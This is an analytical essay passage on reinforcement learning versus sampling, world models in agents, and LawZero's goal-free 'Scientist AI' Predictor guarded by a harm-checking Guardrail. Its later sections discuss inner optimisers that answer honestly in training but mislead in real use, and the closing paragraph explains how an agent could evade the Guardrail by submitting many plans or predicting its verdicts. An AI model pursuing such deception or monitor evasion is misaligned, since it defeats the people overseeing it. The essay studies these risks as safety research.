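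The difference between improving an old ability and creating a new one may only be a matter of degree. If a base model has a one in 100,000 chance of solving a problem, it has about a 0.3 percent chance of solving it in 256 attempts, so researchers would probably conclude that it can't. Training that raised the chance to one in two would, in practice, have given the model a new ability. Many attempts are useful only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the right answer. Someone who asks a medical question only once needs the first answer to be good.

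### Getting more from the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a base model could match these gains without further training. Their method favours answers whose probability *as a whole* is high under the model. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4. Opening B leads to two, each with probability 0.3. Ordinary sampling picks B 60 percent of the time, although the most probable complete answer begins with A. Karan and Du raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which gives 0.0256 for A and 2 × 0.0081 = 0.0162 for B, so their method picks A 61 percent of the time.

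A model can't list every possible answer, so their program writes a draft, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities, and repeats the process. The program never learns whether an answer is correct. These are the percentages that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, got right:

| Test | Base model | Base model with the new sampling | After reinforcement learning |
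|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which may be why it helped less with programming. The new sampling is slow because it generates almost nine times as much text per answer. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made it up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewriting where the model is uncertain, generally without losing accuracy.

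Karan and Du's sampling may not work on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The sampling brought no consistent improvement and made the model's answers more likely to end in repetition. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model caught up, solving 61.6 percent against the trained model's 61.4.

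Zhang and colleagues then ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the program used the trained model's choice. These substitutions affected only about 4 percent of tokens but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to recover 35 percent.

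The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But when the researchers used simple rules to insert "Wait" into the base model's answers, the base model did worse. The word seems to help only in the right places, which fits Gwern's argument that a system becomes more intelligent by learning to direct its own computation. A few tokens can have a large influence, though, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on them. Answers with the borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

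A model can learn when to check its arithmetic without acquiring any goal beyond solving the problem. These experiments measured accuracy and the variety of answers, but didn't test whether the trained models had acquired goals along with the gain in skill. The models were also small. As far as is public, the strongest current models learn first by prediction and then by large-scale reinforcement learning. Their developers don't publish full details, and outsiders can't compare such a model with one trained using the same amount of computing but only on prediction. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to reach the highest competence, but we don't know whether it is necessary.

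### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger teacher, did extend what a model could solve. A student of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. The student learned by predicting its teacher's text and received no reward for correct answers. So a model that only learns to predict can gain a skill that another model acquired through reinforcement learning, although the teacher still needed that training.

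Strategies for gathering information might generalize in the same way. Suppose a program learned to predict the next test in a thousand records of engineers who found cable breaks by repeatedly halving the stretch left to search. It would have learned how to experiment from the records alone, and could then use the method on a cable of a different length.

Silver and colleagues reply that offline learning works mainly for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. This seriously limits the discovery of new methods. But a learner may be able to combine old methods in new ways, and data from many fields contain methods that could be combined in far more ways than anyone has tried.

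Copying an expert's actions also carries a more subtle risk, which is that a predictor can mistake its own actions for evidence. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have bacterial infections. The doctors see a test result that doesn't appear in their notes, and they prescribe antibiotics to 90 percent of patients with bacterial infections and 10 percent of the others. Anyone who reads in the notes that a patient got antibiotics should put the chance of a bacterial infection at

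(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A program that has learned from these notes prescribes for new patients without seeing the test. It writes "antibiotics" for half of them, because that is how often the doctors did. If it reads its own prescription as though a doctor had written it, it assigns a 90 percent probability to a bacterial infection. The chance is still 50 percent, because the program's choice did not depend on the test result.

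To avoid this mistake, the program has to distinguish actions it chose from actions it observed. It could learn the difference by prescribing and seeing what happens, or from records that include prescriptions made at random. Either would teach it that its own choices are not evidence about the patient. A system that acts therefore needs information about where an action came from, which ordinary text doesn't reliably supply, but it doesn't need to prefer healthy patients.

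### Agents need world models

Conversely, achieving goals might require knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings. Here, a world model is the probability of each next state of the world given the current state and an action.

The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, an agent that will push a sticky door 100 times must first choose whether its goal is for the door to open at least 30 times or fewer than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. The choice is then repeated with higher numbers in place of 30. If the agent keeps choosing "at least" until the number reaches about 70, then switches to "fewer than", the door must open on about 70 percent of pushes.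 An observer can learn this without pushing the door or looking inside the agent.

The error in each extracted probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps must have a model accurate to within 24 percentage points. For goals of 101 steps, the model must be accurate to within 7.5 percentage points.

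Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model. Someone who wants a single snack from a vending machine needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't, and to less general agents. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent *uses* the model to plan, only that the agent's choices contain the information.

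Richens and colleagues trained an agent on records of random moves in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. With longer records, the agent could achieve longer goals, and the model of the world they extracted from it became more accurate. The agent learned to achieve goals even though the moves in its training data weren't directed at any goal. Random moves would be far less informative in a world as large as ours, because most of them would lead to nothing interesting.

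The theorem does not show that a world model requires an agent. A chart can contain the knowledge a sailor needs to reach every port on a coast, but the chart has no goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, which need not pursue goals. Richens and colleagues themselves describe "passive oracles", which some safety researchers want to build instead of agents, as "essentially world models".

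They also compare their method with planning. A planner uses a world model and a goal to work out what to do, whereas their method uses an agent's goal and behaviour to work out the world model. A planner needs the goal as a separate input because the world model doesn't include one. This separation also makes it easy to turn a world model into an agent, because a planner with an accurate model can pursue any well-defined goal without further experience of the world.

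## The Scientist AI: an attempt to build understanding without goals

An accurate world model has no goal until someone attaches a planner to it. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, wants to build a "Scientist AI" whose central part still has no goals however capable it becomes. That part would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Any goals would be in separate code, where people could read and change them.

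### The three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as resting on three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. This description draws on ideas from the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. The paper claims that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can't move, may be brilliant but has no affordances. A brilliant system with many affordances but no goals would have no reason to use them in any particular way.

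Removing one pillar should therefore be enough, but each is a matter of degree, so the design limits two of them for safety. The system's only output is a probability, which limits its affordances, and its training gives it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Safety depends mostly on this absence of goals, because the limit on affordances is weaker. Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its users. A probability it reports can change what a government or an investor does, for example.

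LawZero compares the Scientist AI to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will land without preferring any outcome. The comparison shows that prediction without preference is possible. But a physics simulator doesn't have to learn its laws, and nobody could forecast an election by simulating particles. LawZero needs a system that learns, stays just as neutral, and can predict far more.

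The Scientist AI would also have to be less curious than a human scientist. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages their predictions and has no drive to find an experiment that would distinguish between them. In active inference terms, it lacks even the interest in information that can make a system leave a dark room.

### From the 2025 plan to the 2026 theorem

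The February 2025 plan combined a world model, which would generate theories of cause and effect, with an "inference machine", which would use those theories to answer questions. The inference machine would be trained partly on artificial examples produced by the world model. Bengio and colleagues argued that describing how the world works can be much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. As a stopgap, they proposed adapting an existing language model to check other AIs' actions for possible harm.

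In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published that November, Bengio (2025) added the argument that predictors with goals are so rare that training is very unlikely to produce one by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026, tries to turn this argument into a theorem. By then the design centred on the part that estimates probabilities, now called the Predictor, which received hypotheses from a second network, the Explainer. The 2025 guarantees had mainly concerned the end result of training with unlimited computing power, while the theorem also covers the imperfect Predictors produced along the way.

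### Turning text into evidence

A system that learns to continue people's text may pick up their false claims as well as their purposes. LawZero's remedy is *contextualisation*, which rewrites each piece of text as a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Only direct measurements, computational results and proved theorems enter the data as plain facts.

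In Anscombe's example, this amounts to copying every shopping list into the detective's notebook. "Butter" becomes "the man's list said butter", which is a statement about the man rather than an instruction. Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people who make them.

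LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes AIs more likely to reproduce it. Contextualisation should weaken this effect but not remove the ability to imitate. If asked what a particular person would write next, the Predictor should give much the same answer as a base model. To find out what is true, a user has to ask in the form reserved for facts.

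A system trained only on records of claims might never learn to answer in that form. So whenever a record shows someone claiming X, training also makes the Predictor estimate the probability that X is true, since X being true is one possible reason the person said it.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to a statement given all the data. Suppose the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure starts with a probability of 0.5. A research group would announce such an effect 80 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. One announcement raises the probability to 0.73, and a second, from an independent group, raises it to 0.88. But if the second group only repeated the first group's claim, the probability should stay at 0.73, so the records need to include their sources.

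The Predictor should also average over theories instead of choosing one. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives an action a 40 percent chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the Predictor should answer 20 percent. *Safety from Honesty* calls such answers honest because they don't depend on what anyone would do with them. They can still be wrong if the data are poor or the starting assumptions are bad.

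### Training without consequences

LawZero calls its training *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it may not reward, rank or select a Predictor based on the actual, expected or hoped-for effects of its answers. Otherwise, the Predictor could have an incentive to make its own predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. To avoid creating a similar incentive, the developers score the Predictor only on a fixed set of data.

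The rule also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on how accurate they proved after release. Developers can add later observations to the data for a new Predictor, but can't use them to correct the current one. Following this rule would take discipline, because companies naturally drop forecasting systems that disappoint their customers.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Its training includes questions of the form "If you answered q, how likely would Y be?" In the earlier example of the bank whose survival depended on its forecast, the Predictor should report that 5, 50 or 95 percent would each prove accurate if announced, so a further rule has to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, which would presumably be 50 percent. *Safety from Honesty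 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also allows the surrounding code to choose the forecast with the least predicted harm, which would be 5 percent. Each rule embodies a preference, but one that people would have written down. Getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical version of consequence-invariance. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence which way it goes. Swapping left and right throughout this world would not change the evidence, so the Predictor's answers should swap too. If it pulls the marker toward 5 on one side of the line, it must pull just as hard toward −5 on the other, so it can't steer the marker to 5 from everywhere. But it could steer the marker to 0, because 0 stays in the same place when left and right swap. The paper notes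 this gap and leaves open exactly how the mathematical property relates to the ban on rewarding consequences.

### Where the goals go

The Explainer generates hypotheses that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. If the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that winds will be high. Suppose the Predictor assigns high winds a probability of 0.3, and estimates the probability of closure as 0.8 with high winds and 0.05 without them. The overall probability of closure is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, and a user can see the reasoning behind it.

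Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral, because the Predictor judges whatever the Explainer suggests. They compare this to police who bring charges and a court that decides on them. But a court can reach the wrong verdict if the police never bring it important evidence, and an Explainer that never mentioned high winds could likewise make the Predictor's answer worse.

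The surrounding code, called the Scaffold, runs searches, uses other tools and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it runs a check called the Guardrail. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 1 to 3 percent increases the log-odds by 1.12, whereas a rise from 50 to 52 percent increases them by only 0.08, so the check is sensitive to proportionally large increases in small risks. If releasing the answer would increase the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would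 lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, the whole system therefore has a goal, since it would release different answers if they had different effects. The paper acknowledges that the guarded system is deliberately sensitive to consequences. LawZero has moved the goal of avoiding harm out of the learned network and into code that people can inspect, much as some active-inference models keep beliefs in one matrix and preferences in another. This separation holds only to the extent that the Predictor is neutral, because the Scaffold relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm.

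### The safety bound

Even with a harmless target, training might stop at a Predictor that is dangerously misleading. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. It groups Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The theorem is then:

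probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's internal numbers are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

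The proof is short. Wherever training stops, the Predictor falls into some band, and at most a share C × R of the Predictors in each band are dangerous, so the overall share is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this with Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the 2026 paper's example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 risky turns each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

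Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, though. A Predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and the share could then be close to one in a hundred. According to the paper, its figure is only illustrative, the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the rarity could disappear if harmful errors barely affect the loss. R is therefore an empirical question, and the huge exponents give little indication of its value.

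Go also shows why rarity isn't enough. AlphaZero learned to win despite odds like those Bengio describes, because its training rewarded winning. So training can make something very rare enormously more likely if there is a signal for it. LawZero's training removes that signal for harm, which is a good reason to expect C to be much smaller. But a trait that training rewards for its accuracy, such as skill at modelling manipulative people, might happen to be correlated with danger.

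### What the paper assumes and leaves out

Besides small values of C and R, the safety and accuracy arguments rest on several assumptions:

- Contextualisation works. The paper lists what it must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it.
- The Predictor gets close to the posterior, given enough data and computing power.
- The form reserved for facts keeps its meaning. "X is true" must not come to mean "people would say that X is true".
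- Nobody has designed the data or the starting assumptions so that honest answers would steer the world toward harm.
- Even a perfect Predictor is safe behind the Guardrail over a long period of use. Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one.

In the theorem, danger also depends on the posterior, not on what would really happen. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor that fails to warn about it doesn't count as dangerous. The paper also leaves it to people to specify the harm.

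The paper's formal case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, queries designed to trick the Predictor, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents that use a Predictor as a component. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that the case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". It also concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, but a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful for deliberate misuse, such as poisoning someone.

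The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It proposes checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it answers factual questions differently from questions about what people say. Researchers could also search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales.

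### Hidden optimisers and hidden knowledge

A Predictor might contain an inner optimiser that answers well during training and misleads people later. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that, whatever the source of the misleading answers, serious harm would still require a coordinated pattern of errors, and such patterns are rare and get no reward. Training must also include a minimum share of questions about harm, so these errors should raise the loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running scheme harder.

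These are useful obstacles, but an optimiser that erred only on questions it recognised as coming from real use might never make an error that raised its loss in training. It would then be in one of the low-loss bands, and the only argument against it would be that such optimisers are rare.

Bengio and colleagues also consider a theory of the world that contains a hidden agenda. They assume that a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its description, so an agenda that takes ten bits to describe would make the theory 1,024 times less probable. This is evidence against hidden agendas in the theories the Predictor evaluates, but weaker evidence about what the network does internally, because extra complexity in the network may not carry the same penalty.

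A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a system to report what it knows instead of what a person would say. Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, users can trust the system when it is highly confident that a statement is true, though it may not report everything it could work out. When a question has no certain answer, such as whether an action will cause harm, users can ask whether the *probability* lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95, a question that does have a certain answer. If the system isn't sure that an action is safe, people should hold off.

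All this depends on the factual form keeping its meaning, and Bengio said that a drift in meaning was a failure he couldn't completely rule out. LawZero argues that training should favour the factual reading because a single fact, such as a drug's real effect, explains many separate claims about it. But "what well-informed people believe" would explain most of those claims too. The two readings differ only where well-informed people are wrong, which is where the Predictor would be most valuable. Direct measurements could distinguish the readings in medicine, but it is harder to see what would do so for a question like whether someone is being manipulated.

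### Competing with agents and working inside them

Gwern's argument that agents learn more because they choose their own data also applies to the Scientist AI. LawZero would leave those choices to the Scaffold or to people. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate program that suggests experiments for people to carry out, based on how much each would reveal. The Predictor could also learn about cause and effect from records of other people's experiments. The 2026 paper allows a learned component to choose searches and other tools, as long as its training defines success as better predictions and not as some effect on the world. That component would be goal-directed in the same narrow sense as the tool that chose where to test a broken cable.

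Training the Predictor itself through interaction would break the rule about consequences, so LawZero can't copy the reinforcement learning that has made other models much better at mathematics and programming. LawZero also doesn't plan to start from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned to imitate people, so it would have to pay for training from scratch. Nobody has shown that a pure predictor can match the best agents under these restrictions.

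LawZero wants the Scientist AI to check the actions of agents that people don't trust, as well as answer scientists' questions. It could accept a less capable system if answering questions were the only job, but a Scientist AI that fell far behind the agents would fail as a check on them. Theoretical work from 2025 suggests that filters much weaker than the models they guard can't reliably catch every harmful request. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a guardrail be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

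Users could also turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer and reporting what happened. When an audience member raised this, Bengio replied that such agency would at least be under people's control, and that anyone who doesn't want it can avoid asking what agents would do. His reply addresses accidental agency but not misuse. To limit misuse, LawZero would restrict access and use a second copy of the system to screen out harmful questions.

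The case for the theorem is much weaker when the Predictor guards another AI. It relies on harmful errors being rare because they would have to line up by chance, but an agent trying to get past the Guardrail could look for errors that suited it. If the Predictor wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tried 50,000 different plans would have about a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one approved. People would probably notice tens of thousands of rejections, but an agent that could predict the Guardrail's verdicts would only need to submit a plan that would pass.
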